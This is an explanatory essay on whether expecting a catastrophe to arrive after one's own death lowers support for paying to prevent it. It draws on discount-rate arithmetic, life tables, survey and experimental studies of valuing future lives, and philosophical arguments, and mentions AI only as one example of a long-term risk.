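# Does Believing a Catastrophe Lies Beyond One's Lifetime Reduce Support for Preventing It?

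## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Governments can spend money now to prevent disasters that may not arrive for decades, such as the later effects of climate change, an asteroid impact or a loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. A common explanation for why voters might refuse to pay is that they neglect disasters they do not expect to live to see. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have tested parts of that explanation, often under different names and with different measures of support.

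Suppose a 60-year-old American's government proposes a tax of $100 a year to avert a disaster due in 15, 40 or 100 years. The tax, the number of lives at stake and the chance of success are the same in each case. The first question is whether the person's support falls as the disaster gets further away. The second is whether it falls by an extra amount once the date passes the point at which they will probably have died. Support could fall steadily with delay without death making any difference, so a yes to the first question doesn't answer the second.

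The chance of living to see the disaster differs greatly across the three dates. According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which applies American death rates for 2023, a 60-year-old man lives an average of 21.8 more years and a 60-year-old woman 24.7. About 74% of these men and 83% of these women reach 75, so most would be alive for a disaster 15 years off. Only about 1% of the men and 3% of the women reach 100, so few would be alive for one 40 years off. Nearly everyone now alive, including newborns, would die before a disaster 100 years off.

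### From a distant date to a refusal to pay

The popular claim is that people who see a threat as distant conclude that it will not harm them, so they care less about it and therefore will not pay to prevent it. Each of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

A date that seems distant can still fall within a person's lifetime. A 30-year-old has about the same chance of living another 40 years as a 60-year-old has of living another 15. A person who is sure they will die before a catastrophe may still care about it because of grandchildren, a home town, or a conviction that a death in 2126 is as bad as a death now. Someone who does care less may still pay for prevention if the tax is small enough, and someone who cares a great deal may refuse because they doubt that any government will keep a programme going for a century. This makes it hard to infer motives from votes, since the person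 who doubts the government would give the same answer in a poll as a person who cares only about their own lifetime.

Two terms help distinguish the early links. Personal exposure is the chance that the catastrophe would harm the respondent, which depends on its date, its place and the respondent's remaining years. Psychological distance is how far away something feels. *Construal-level theory of psychological distance* (Trope and Liberman, 2010) defines it relative to the self in the here and now, along four dimensions: time, space, social closeness and likelihood. Greater exposure often goes with less distance, but not always. A flood due next year in a country the respondent will never visit is close in time but involves no personal exposure. A heart attack at 70 may feel very distant to a 40-year-old smoker whose exposure is high.

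### Why later harms count for less

Temporal discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes, for whatever reason. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) includes any reason for caring less about a later consequence, such as uncertainty or the expectation that one's tastes will change. It reserves "time preference" for the preference for having well-being now over having it later. Pure time preference means discounting the future only because it is later, leaving aside uncertainty and future wealth.

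The distinction dates back to at least 1834, when, as Frederick and colleagues recount, the Scottish economist John Rae argued that the uncertainty of life discouraged saving, and pointed to the free spending of sailors and soldiers. Rae treated the pull of immediate pleasure as a separate cause. A sailor who expects to drown may spend his wages quickly even if he is not impatient.

The standard way to put numbers on discounting uses a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year of delay. With a yearly rate *r* and a delay of *t* years, the weight is

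weight = 1 / (1 + *r*)^*t*

At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm one year away counts for 1/1.03, or about 97%, of its present weight, and a harm two years away counts for about 94%. Over a century, the discount compounds to a factor of about 19.2 (1.03 to the power of 100), so the harm keeps roughly 5% of its weight. At 1%, the factor is about 2.7, and the harm keeps 37%. Saving 1,000 people a century from now would then be worth as much as saving 52 people today at the 3% rate and 370 at the 1% rate, about a sevenfold difference.

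For the 60-year-old, the numbers line up like this:

| Disaster due in | Men still alive | Women still alive | Weight at 1% a year | Weight at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 74% | 83% | 86% | 64% |
| 40 years | 1% | 3% | 67% | 31% |
| 100 years | 0% | 0% | 37% | 5% |

Impatience accounts for only a small part of the discount rates that governments use. HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), written for British officials who compare public projects, described a rate of 3.5%. This included 0.5 percentage points for impatience, or pure time preference, and 1 point for unpredictable catastrophes. The other 2 points were added because people are expected to be richer later, so an extra pound will do less for them. The British government has since cut the headline rate to 3% (University of York, 2026). A harm a century away would keep about 61% of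 its present weight if it were discounted only for pure time preference, at the Treasury's 0.5% a year.

Not all of those parts apply to a disaster that kills people. The HM Treasury guidance left out the wealth component for effects on health and life, on the ground that an extra year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), the study behind the cut to 3%, recommended a lower rate of 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, such as pandemic preparedness, which bring the most benefit when society is doing worst. Its recommended rates also decline for later years. Under that schedule, a benefit a century away keeps about a third of its weight if it comes from a social insurance project, against about 8% for an ordinary project. These rates are meant for appraising public spending and do not measure what voters feel.

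Scholars disagree about whether pure time preference belongs in the calculation when the people who benefit are not yet born. Schelling (2000), in *Intergenerational and International Discounting*, argued that it always concerns a person's own consumption. On that view, a 60-year-old who gives less weight to the people of 2126 is not showing impatience, because the 60-year-old is not waiting for anything. The philosopher William MacAskill, quoted in Nautilus, argues similarly that if a child will cut herself on a broken bottle on a hiking trail, it should not matter whether she does so next week or in a hundred years. The HM Treasury guidance kept the 0.5% for pure time preference in its main rate, but told officials to repeat the calculation without it for projects that run past 50 years.

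### Telling a steady decline from a drop at death

A lifetime threshold is a drop in support for a policy at the end of a person's own life that is larger than the drop for an equal delay before or after it. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) distinguishes the strong claim that such a threshold exists from the weaker claim that people prefer policies whose benefits arrive within their lifetime to policies whose benefits arrive later. Only the strong claim requires people to care specially about their own lifetime, because anyone who prefers earlier benefits will also prefer benefits before their death to benefits after it.

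If support is plotted against delay, steady discounting produces a line that slopes down and passes the person's death without a kink. Under a lifetime threshold, the line falls gently, then sharply around the time of death, then gently again. In the extreme case, the person treats all dates within their lifetime alike and all dates beyond it alike, so the line is flat before and after the drop.

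These shapes can be hard to tell apart. In the table above, at 3% a year, the weight falls by 33 points between year 15 and year 40, but by only 25 points over the following 60 years. A researcher who asked about only those three dates would see support drop sharply across the person's probable death and then level off, even if the person had never thought about their own death. This happens because compounding removes more points in the early years. A fairer comparison uses equal gaps and measures the proportion lost in each. At 3%, any 25-year delay removes about 52% of the remaining weight, whether it starts in year 15 or year 40. A lifetime threshold would show up as one 25-year stretch that removes a clearly larger proportion than its neighbours.

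Comparing people of different ages gives a second check. If support falls sharply once a catastrophe lies beyond a person's own lifetime, the drop should come at a longer delay for a 30-year-old than for a 60-year-old. If only the delay matters, any sharp drop should come at the same delay for both.

Even a real threshold would probably look blurred, because nobody knows when they will die. Among men now aged 60, the share still alive falls from 74% at 75 to 42% at 85 and about 7% at 95. If each man's support collapsed for policies whose benefits came after his own death, the group's average would still decline over two decades or more. A researcher can avoid this problem by saying that a policy's benefits will come "after your lifetime" without giving a year, but that wording may make people think about death when they otherwise wouldn't have.

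### Worry, support and payment

Studies of distant threats measure five different things that are easily confused. Worry is a feeling about the threat. A priority ranking compares the threat with other problems, so climate change can fall in the ranking because prices have gone up, even if people are just as concerned about the climate. Policy support is agreement with a particular measure, often with no cost attached. Willingness to pay is the most a person says they would give, or does give, for a stated reduction in risk. Actual payment is the money a person hands over.

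Suppose a leaflet convinces the 60-year-old that the disaster will come in 15 years rather than 40. They may worry more without supporting the tax any more than before, perhaps because they already backed it, think the scheme will fail, or cannot spare $100. People can also pay for protection without worrying, as many do when they insure their houses against fire. A study that finds more worry therefore provides evidence about caring, the middle of the popular chain, but the step from caring to paying needs its own test.

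People who say how much they would pay do not have to pay it. A real donation is better evidence of commitment, but the amounts in experiments tend to be small, and the decision also depends on whether the donor trusts the charity. A person could also consistently vote for a tax and decline to donate, because a tax binds everyone while a donation binds only the giver. Because of such differences, some researchers measure more than one outcome. In *Climate Change From a Distance*, for instance, Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues (2019) asked Australians about policies to cut carbon emissions and, separately, about their willingness to make personal sacrifices. They also used donations as an outcome in an experiment.

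### What each kind of study can show

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options whose features the researcher varies at random. One policy might save 1,000 lives in 30 years for £50 million, and another 5,000 lives in 65 years for £100 million. Because the date is randomized independently of the lives and the cost, a tendency to pick earlier policies must come from the date or from something people infer from it. Researchers often report a marginal mean, which in an experiment with two options is the share of times that people choose an option with a given feature. A value of 0.5 means that the feature neither helps nor hurts. The method works well for finding a lifetime threshold and can show how many extra lives make up for a longer wait. It is less useful for identifying motives, because a respondent who rejects a 100-year policy may simply doubt that it would save the lives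 promised. And when people must pick one of the two policies, their choices do not show whether they would want either.

A framing experiment gives random groups different descriptions of the same problem and compares their answers. One group might read about floods in its own region this decade and another about floods abroad in 2100. If the first group is more willing to pay, the description caused the difference. It is less clear which part of the description did so, because this example changes the place as well as the date, and a nearby flood may also seem more likely. The effect also may not last. Wang, Hurlstone and colleagues stress in *Construal Level Theory and Psychological Distancing*, a primer on the psychology of environmental threats, that how a person pictures an issue shifts from moment to moment. An answer given two minutes after reading a paragraph may therefore be a poor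 guide to a vote next year.

In a correlational survey, researchers measure what people believe and what they support, without trying to change either, and look for patterns. They can cover a whole country and ask about real policies, but they cannot establish which belief came first. In the same primer, Wang and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes call climate change distant as a way of expressing doubt about it. If so, the doubt produces both the sense of distance and the opposition to climate policy, and telling people the harm will come sooner would not reduce their opposition.

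Comparing 70-year-olds with 25-year-olds to test whether lifetimes matter raises a similar difficulty, because the two groups also grew up in different decades and differ in income and politics. Barnfield adds that young and old alike might prefer benefits that arrive while they are alive. The comparison will miss this shared preference if every delay in the survey is short enough for both groups to outlive, or if every delay is too long for either. A proper test needs each group to choose between benefits that arrive during its own members' lifetimes and benefits that arrive after their deaths.

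## Why the end of one's life might matter: self-interest, concern for others and uncertainty

A catastrophe cannot kill someone who has already died. That is the most direct reason why the end of a person's life might change how much they would give up to prevent one. Other reasons for giving less weight to a late catastrophe, such as impatience, weaker ties to the people it would hit, or doubt that the money will help, can apply at any date. A formula keeps them apart. For a catastrophe due in *T* years,

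support = *q*(T) × *d*(T) × [*s*(T) × *v* + *m* × *w*(T)]

- *s*(T) is the person's chance of still being alive in *T* years, and *v* is what they would lose if the catastrophe struck them then. Multiplied together, they make up self-interest.
- *m* is how much the person cares about other people, and *w*(T) is how close they feel to the people who will be alive in *T* years.
- *d*(T) is whatever weight remains after pure time preference.
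- *q*(T) is the chance that money spent now will actually prevent the harm.

Self-interest and concern for others are added together, so either alone can make a person want prevention. Doubt scales down everything in the bracket, so someone who is sure that the money will be wasted (*q* = 0) gives no support, however much they care. The place of *d* is debatable. If Schelling is right that pure time preference applies only to a person's own consumption, *d* belongs inside the bracket, next to *v*.

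### A 45-year-old at four dates

The chance of being alive is the only term that official statistics supply. In *United States Life Tables, 2024*, Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera (2026) calculated how many of 100,000 newborns would survive to each age if American death rates stayed at their 2024 levels. On that assumption, 95,262 would reach 45 and 70,090 would reach 75, so a 45-year-old has a 74% chance of living another 30 years. The true chance is somewhat higher if death rates keep falling. Based on the Social Security Administration's figures, only about 1 in 1,250 men and 1 in 380 women aged 45 will live to 105.

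Now take three 45-year-olds, and score each one's support for preventing an immediate disaster as 100. None of them has any pure time preference.

The selfish one cares about nobody else and trusts the programme completely, so their support depends only on their chance of being alive when the catastrophe comes. The impartial one cares equally about everyone, whenever they live. Their own life is one among billions, so self-interest has too little weight to affect their support. The doubtful one shares the impartial one's values but thinks that each year brings a 2% chance (a figure invented for illustration) that a later government will scrap the programme or that events will make it useless.

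| Disaster due in | Age by then | Purely selfish | Impartial | Impartial but doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 55 | 96 | 100 | 82 |
| 30 years | 75 | 74 | 100 | 55 |
| 60 years | 105 | 0.2 | 100 | 30 |
| 100 years | 145 | 0 | 100 | 13 |

Over the first 30 years, the doubtful altruist's support falls faster than the selfish person's. Researchers who asked people only about the next three decades could easily mistake one for the other. They also couldn't distinguish doubt from impatience, because a pure time preference of 2% a year would produce almost the same numbers as those in the last column.

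Economists sometimes mix the two on purpose. Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change set the rate of pure time preference at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity will have died out. That chance is a reason to lower *q* in the formula, but only by about 10% over a century.

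### Why self-interest does not produce a cliff

The selfish person's support falls gradually, though the table makes the drop look sudden because it skips from year 30 to year 60. In ten-year steps, support goes 96, 88, 74, 46, 11, 0.2. The largest drop is 35 points, between the ages of 85 and 95, and support never falls by more than about 4 points in a single year. It would drop abruptly, at year 37, only if the person knew they would die at 82. Because a selfish person who thinks in probabilities is unsure when they will die, their curve is smooth even before a researcher averages it with other people's.

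Even these figures probably overstate how abruptly support declines, because they treat death at 85 as just as great a loss as death at 55. According to Arias and colleagues, the average American has 36.5 years left at 45, 27.7 at 55, 12.5 at 75 and 6.7 at 85. If *v* is proportional to the remaining years of life, selfish support falls to 73 for a disaster in 10 years, 25 for one in 30 and 8 for one in 40. A discount rate of 4.7% a year would produce about the same decline over the first 30 years, so a purely selfish person could be mistaken for someone with ordinary impatience.

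So a survey that finds no sharp drop in support at the end of life does not rule out self-interest, and this limits what Barnfield's test of the lifetime threshold, described in a later section, can show. The far dates are more informative because a purely selfish 45-year-old has no reason to pay for prevention 100 years out. Any support at that date must come from concern for others or from something outside the formula, such as wanting to look decent to the interviewer. Most people presumably have both motives to some degree. Someone who weighted self and others equally, and felt as close to future people as to present ones, would score 98, 87, 50 and 50 at the four dates, so their support would fall during their probable lifetime and then level off.

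### Scheffler's doomsday

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that people care more than most of them realise about what happens to others after they themselves die. In *The Afterlife* (2012), lectures that later became the book *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler imagines that you will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. He predicts that few people would dismiss this because they would already be dead, and that people would also lose interest in much of what they now do. Cancer researchers, for example, work towards a cure that may come after they die, but they would see much less point in it if everyone else were about to die too.

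In the doomsday case, your family and friends die early, which might be enough to explain the horror. Scheffler therefore adds a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and no one has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early in this case, but Scheffler still expects apathy and despair over the absence of strangers who were never conceived. Everyone now alive will also die before very long, yet world leaders don't treat that as a crisis. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, it matters more to us that these unknown people come into existence than that we ourselves survive.

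All these reactions are predictions, which weakens the argument. Scheffler admits this, does not claim that everyone would share them, and mainly has in mind people who do not believe in a life after death. One objection is that the infertile generation despairs because it had expected humanity to continue. People who had always known they were the last might accept it as calmly as the rest of us accept our own mortality. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, but his answer is also a guess.

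Some of the dismay might also be about how humanity ends, since people may care more that it ends well than that it continues. Some could be self-interest, because growing old in a world with no younger nurses, farmers or electricians would be frightening. The doomsday case removes that fear, since the disaster comes only after you die, but it again involves the early deaths of people you love.

If Scheffler is right about how people would react, *m* × *w* is well above zero just after a person's death. But we can't infer from the thought experiment how quickly *w* falls over the following century, or whether someone who would be appalled by the end of the world would pay $100 a year to make it slightly less likely.

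### Far away in time, or just strangers?

People seem to care less about those who live further in the future. The usual explanation is pure time preference, which philosophers also call time bias. Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues instead that people care less about those who feel socially distant, and that most people in the far future feel distant in this way. In the formula, *w* would then account for the decline, rather than *d*.

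Part of the case is that impatience seems to depend on having to wait, which people no longer do once they are dead. When offered one cookie now or two in ten hours, many people feel some pull towards the one. If they were about to be unconscious for those ten hours, so that the two cookies seemed to arrive within seconds, most of that pull would disappear.

Greene also borrows an example from Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit, in which Cleopatra's extra helping of dessert causes someone to die of cancer many centuries later. She might well put her dessert ahead of a stranger's life. She would be much less likely to care whether the stranger died in 1522 or 2022, though discounting over those 500 years would give the two deaths enormously different weights.

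The experimental support is weaker. Greene cites studies in which time bias shrank or disappeared when people judged events in someone else's life. But one of these studies compared how much people thought someone should be paid for unpleasant work already done and for work still to come. They wanted more for future work only when it was their own. Because this result concerns the past and the future, it may not apply to a choice between two future dates, such as 2050 and 2150.

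Under time bias, a harm matters less and less as the delay grows. If Greene is right, the decline in support should instead level off at some point, since the people of 2226 are hardly more socially distant from us than the people of 2126. Any drop should also come later than one's own death, because the people one loves most are often younger. A 45-year-old will almost certainly not be alive in 60 years, but their 10-year-old child has a 79% chance of being alive then, at 70, according to the tables by Arias and colleagues. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, whom Beard and Kaczmarek discuss, makes a related proposal that the present generation as a whole may care more about the next generation because it consists of their children. Concern would then depend on distance in the family tree rather than distance in time.

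Some people seem to favour those nearer in time, even when everyone involved is a stranger. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, describes a woman trapped for life in a bunker who can stop only one of two missiles. One will kill the 5,000 people of a town in five days, and the other will kill 6,000 people in another town in seventy years. Many people have told Lloyd that the woman should save the 5,000. Lloyd stipulates that little will change in seventy years, so that the two towns are equally easy to picture and equally unlike her. If that stipulation works, social distance cannot explain the answer.

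A cautious reader might reasonably not put much weight on these reactions, because they come from conversations and a listener may assume, without saying so, that somebody will find another way to stop the missile in seventy years. Lloyd acknowledges that the same kind of doubt, *q* in the formula, may affect survey answers.

### What people now alive stand to gain

Preventing catastrophes may be worth voters' money even if they don't care about people not yet born. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley try to show this for the United States, using the standard cost-benefit methods of its government agencies. They start from Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. Together these imply at least a 17% chance of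 a global catastrophe, defined as one that kills at least 5 billion people. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

They then estimate that a package of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, arms control and AI safety research, would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume it would cut the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, and with a steep discount rate of 7% a year, the benefit comes to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share is worth $517 billion,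 still more than the cost.

The 0.1-point figure is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge set of worlds like ours and suggesting that the package would avert a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. Their own best guess is much higher, at 0.5 points. But if the true figure were below about 0.08, the package would cost living Americans more than it gave them.

The argument also depends on the danger being close. A 45-year-old has a 96% chance of being alive in ten years, so self-interest provides nearly all the reason needed to prevent a catastrophe then. If the same reduction in risk came 30 years from now, it would be worth only about $167 billion at a discount rate of 7% a year, even counting every American then alive. At 3%, it would be worth about $520 billion, but more of that would go to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley accept that the most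 dangerous period for AI and pandemics could be more than a decade away.

Some measures would do little for the people alive at any given time. Their example is a refuge from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation. They think governments should spend on these measures what citizens are willing to pay out of moral concern, which is the *m* × *w* part of the formula. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year, that would be $1.65 billion a year.

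### When the harm comes and when the work must start

A person could care about a disaster in 2069 as much as one next year and still think there is no hurry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell addressed this view in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replying to the AI researcher Andrew Ng's remark that worrying about dangerous superintelligent AI was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell argues that if people spotted a large asteroid on course to hit the earth in 2069, they would start working on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because they couldn't know how long it would take.

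Lead time is the time needed to prepare and carry out a solution, and the latest safe starting date is the date of the harm minus the lead time. If deflecting the asteroid takes 10 years, work can wait until 2059, but if it takes 45, work should have started in 2024. In the formula, lead time affects *q*, since money spent too late has little chance of working. It doesn't change anyone's chance of being alive in 2069 or how close they feel to the people who will be, so a selfish 80-year-old could accept all of Russell's argument and still refuse to pay.

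The asteroid is also unusually easy to plan for. Everyone in the story knows its date and path, so they can agree that it will hit unless someone stops it, and they can check whether a push has moved it far enough. Real asteroid defence, whose public support a later section examines, mostly has no known impact date. AI has neither a known date nor an agreed path to disaster, and Shulman and Thornley call their estimates for it "the most speculative" of the three. People who start on AI safety decades early may also prepare for systems that nobody ends up building, whereas the asteroid won't change in the meantime. But Russell's reason for starting early was that we don't know how much lead time we need, and we know even less about that for AI than for an asteroid.

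An unknown date can even give selfish people more reason to support prevention. Suppose a 45-year-old thinks that a catastrophe has a one-in-four chance of coming in 10 years and will otherwise come in 100. The expected date is almost 78 years away, when they would be 122. If they knew it would come then, their selfish support would be zero. With the date uncertain, it is 24 out of 100, all because the catastrophe might come early.

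## Choices between saving lives now and saving lives later

Surveys can measure how much people care about those who will live later by asking them to choose between saving lives now and saving lives in the future. *Preferences for Life Saving Programs* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1994) reported three telephone surveys of American households from 1990 and 1991. In one version, the interviewers said that without new controls, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people 25 years from now. The government could afford only one of two programmes that cost the same, one saving 100 lives now and the other saving 200 lives in 25 years. A follow-up question raised the number of later lives for people who had chosen to save lives now, and lowered it for the rest. Other versions used delays of 5, 10, 50 or 100 years.

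Different respondents saw different numbers, so the researchers could estimate how many lives saved later the median respondent would accept in place of one life saved now. The last column below is calculated from the one before it.

| Delay | Later lives equal to one now | Yearly discount rate over the whole delay | Yearly rate since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.3 | 16.8% | 16.8% |
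| 10 years | 3 | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| 25 years | 6 | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| 50 years | 11 | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 100 years | 44 | 3.8% | 2.8% |

(These rates compound continuously, which makes them slightly lower than the once-a-year rates used earlier.)

No single discount rate fits these answers. At a constant annual rate of 16.8%, one life now would equal about 20 million lives in a century, but the median respondent put the figure at 44.

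The timing of the steepest fall also counts against a lifetime threshold. A life loses more than half its weight in the first five years, when nearly all the respondents would still be alive. If their own deaths mattered a great deal, the discount rate should have jumped between years 25 and 50, when many of them would die, but it is lowest then. The slight rise after year 50 probably means little, since the 50-year answers came from the Washington area and the 100-year answers from Maryland. It disappears with the paper's lowest figure for 100 years, 3.4%. But with only five delays and respondents of all ages, there could still be a modest threshold that the averages don't show.

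Respondents also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. About 47% preferred saving 100 people now to saving 7,000 in a century, while about 10% chose the later programme even when it saved fewer lives.

### The reasons people gave

In the Washington survey, people who always chose to save lives now explained why in their own words. About 32% said that one should live day by day, 31% that technology would provide ways to save people later, and 15% that the future is uncertain. Only 6.5% said that the life they saved might be their own or a relative's. Nearly half doubted that spending now was necessary or would work. This doubt falls under *q* in the formula rather than self-interest.

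People may not like to admit to selfish reasons, so Cropper and colleagues looked for self-interest in other ways. In the national survey, 40% said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but these people were not significantly more likely to choose to save lives now. For delays of 25 years or more, the discount rate rose with age, as self-interest predicts. Each extra ten years of age added about 0.7 percentage points, so a 65-year-old's rate would be about 2 points higher than a 35-year-old's.

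Parents were also less patient. Having a child under 18 at home added about 1.5 points at the long delays but made no clear difference at 5 or 10 years. The researchers suggest that parents want to protect their children while they are young, and in 25 years those children will be adults. This result conflicts with the expectation that parenthood makes people care more about the distant future.

Impatience may explain part of the pattern, because people who discounted money steeply also tended to discount lives steeply. Chapman (2001), in *Time preferences for the very long term*, compared outcomes within a generation with outcomes for later generations. Across three experiments, people discounted the two at similar rates, which is evidence against a large drop in value at the boundary between generations.

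### Sharing lives among generations

The same public can look almost impartial between generations when asked a different question. *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (Graham, Bland and colleagues, 2017) describes a study by Shane Frederick in which American voters and students chose between two programmes that would each save 300 lives. One would save all 300 in the respondent's own generation. The other would save 100 in that generation, 100 in their children's and 100 in their grandchildren's. About 80% chose the equal split.

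Someone with the discount rates in the table should have rejected the equal split. If generations are 25 years apart, the 100 lives in the children's generation count as about 16 present lives and the 100 in the grandchildren's as about 9. The equal split is then worth about 125 present lives, compared with 300 for the alternative. Anyone who simply adds up lives and discounts later ones at all should choose the alternative.

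Perhaps a question with a date makes people think about new technology and failed plans, while a question about generations makes them think about fairness, especially when the other option leaves their children's generation with nothing. Frederick's result therefore can't establish that people value later lives equally, but it is evidence against treating "44 lives in a century" as a fixed fact about the public.

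Graham and colleagues put a less extreme choice to a random sample of nearly 10,000 British adults. Respondents chose among three policies that gave greater or lesser benefits to their own, their children's and their grandchildren's generations. Some chose among health policies that save lives, and others among policies that protect homes and businesses from floods. In both cases, only a minority picked the policy that most benefited their own generation. However, many of the grandchildren are already alive, so love of family could explain this result even if respondents had no concern for strangers in 2150.

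A small Dutch survey tried to separate the two. In *Discounting Beyond Death*, Voorintholt (2020) asked 138 acquaintances to divide 100 imaginary lottery tickets among five future generations, first for their own descendants and then for future generations in general. Each ticket carried a 1% chance of a standard of living at least as good as the respondent's own. In both cases, the biggest proportional drop came between the grandchildren's generation and the great-grandchildren's. For generations in general, the median respondent stopped discounting after that, as Greene's account of social distance would predict. The drop came at about the first generation in which people don't expect to meet any relatives, though a sample of one person's acquaintances is weak evidence about anyone else.

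### One certain life against ten uncertain ones

One way to address the doubt that so many people give as their reason is to tell them exactly how likely success is. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law et al., 2024) reports six studies of 5,095 Americans that did this. In Study 1, 246 people chose between saving one person today for certain and saving ten people 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 years from now with a stated chance of success, which rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points.

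The researchers turned each person's choices into an indifference point, which measures how much doubt the person will tolerate. Suppose someone saves the one person today when the chance of saving the ten is 70% or less, and switches to the ten at 80%. The researchers would take the midpoint, 75%, and subtract it from 100% to get an indifference point of 25%. Someone who only counted expected lives would switch at around 10%, because a 10% chance of saving ten people saves one on average, and would have an indifference point of about 90%.

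This works only for people who switch exactly once. In Study 1, judging by the statistics, only 64 of the 246 participants did so at all four dates. The others always chose the same option, went back and forth, or left gaps. Among the 64, tolerance for doubt declined as the future people became more distant, but only by about a third of a standard deviation between 100 and 100,000 years, which is small for a thousandfold increase in delay.

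In two follow-ups, saving the person today had a 50% chance of success. Participants weighed this against saving one future life in Study 2a and ten in Study 2b. For people who switched once, the table gives the average chance of success the future option needed before they chose it.

| Future people live in | One future life | Ten future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 years | 60.1% | 56.6% |
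| 10,000 years | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| 100,000 years | 65.5% | 62.7% |

The difference between the columns is strangely small. A person who needs a 58.4% chance of saving one life in a century should need less than a 6% chance of saving ten. Many participants seem to have compared the percentages and paid little attention to the number of lives, so it is risky to treat their answers as measures of the value they place on a life.

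The answer also depended on which chance the question held fixed. When Study 2a fixed the future chance at 50% and varied the present one, people treated a 50% chance of saving someone in 100 years as equal to a 36.5% chance of saving someone now, which makes a life in a century worth 73% of a present life. When the present chance was fixed at 50% instead, the equivalent future chance was 58.4%, which makes the future life worth 86%. In Cropper's surveys, a life in a century was worth about 2% of a present one.

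Law argues that doubt and distance compound each other, since people tolerated less doubt when the beneficiaries lived in the future. Law acknowledges that a simpler explanation also fits. The formula multiplies concern by the chance of success, so a person who cares less about someone will need better odds before helping them.

These results cannot show whether people become less willing to save lives once the benefit falls after their own death, because even the shortest delay, 100 years, is longer than any participant will live. Participants also faced much starker choices than voters do. To save future lives, they had to let someone die today, whereas a $100 tax comes out of a household budget and rarely has an identifiable victim.

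### Is doubt a reason or an excuse?

People who are more confident that action now can help the future also tend to care more about future generations. Doubt might weaken people's concern, or people who care little might exaggerate their doubt to justify doing nothing. Law's last three studies tested these two explanations.

In Study 3a, 960 people read that experts were at best 10%, 50% or 90% certain that present efforts could reduce future risks. The message changed participants' own certainty, which afterwards averaged 39%, 55% and 72%, respectively. It had no significant effect on their concern for future generations or their support for laws to protect them.

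Study 3b repeated the test with 1,803 people and only the 10% and 90% messages. The 90% message raised perceived certainty by 33 points relative to the 10% message, and this time it also raised both concern for future generations and support for legal reform by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. So doubt seems to reduce support, but this effect accounts for only part of the link between the two. Among people who read the same message, each extra point of certainty went with about half a point of extra concern. If that association were entirely due to certainty raising concern, the 33-point rise in certainty should have raised concern by more than 16 points.

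Study 4 tested whether people with little concern for future generations use doubt as an excuse. Some of the 1,098 participants worked through MacAskill's example of the broken bottle on a hiking trail and reflected on the idea that everyone's welfare matters, whenever they live. The rest read about the importance of drinking water on a hike. The exercise raised concern for future generations and support for reform by 4 points each. Perceived certainty rose by less than 1 point, which was not significant. Law takes this as evidence that low concern does not create doubt, and a Bayesian test favoured no effect on certainty by about 13 to 1.

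The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. If each point of concern produced half a point of certainty, a 4-point change in concern would raise certainty by only 2 points. With about 550 people in each group, chance could shift the difference by about 3 points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect that small. Participants also didn't have to refuse anything, and people are more likely to need an excuse when someone is asking them for money.

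### Weaker feelings about later suffering

People may feel less distress about a future injury than a present one, even if they think both are equally bad. In *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, Coleman and DeSteno asked 399 people to imagine a woman called Mary breaking her ankle while jogging in either 2022 or 2047. Those who read about 2047 felt less distressed, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, but did not expect Mary to be in significantly less pain. A second experiment, about breathing trouble, gave a similar result. Coleman told Nautilus that people accept that pain is pain whenever it occurs, but "just don't care as much about future pain as present pain."

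The same people leaned towards treating 3 patients now over 300 patients in 50 years. Their average answer was 3.2 on a scale from 1 (definitely treat the 3) to 7 (definitely treat the 300). Those who had just imagined Mary in the future leaned less towards the present than those who had imagined her today, and agreed more that future lives count equally. Thinking about a particular future person apparently leads people to give future lives more weight, even if that person arouses less sympathy than someone suffering now.

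The timing of the benefit had only a small effect on giving. In a third experiment, 2,448 people decided how much of $20 to give to a real charity that reduces air pollution. Those told that the charity helped people in the present day offered $10.50 on average, and those told that it helped people 200 years from now offered $9.89. This is a drop of 6%, whereas a discount rate of 3% a year would reduce the weight given to a benefit 200 years away by more than 99%. Each person saw only one description, so nobody had to choose between helping people now and helping people later. That may be why the date mattered so much less than in the telephone surveys. The stakes were also low, because the researchers planned to carry out the decisions of only five people, drawn at random.

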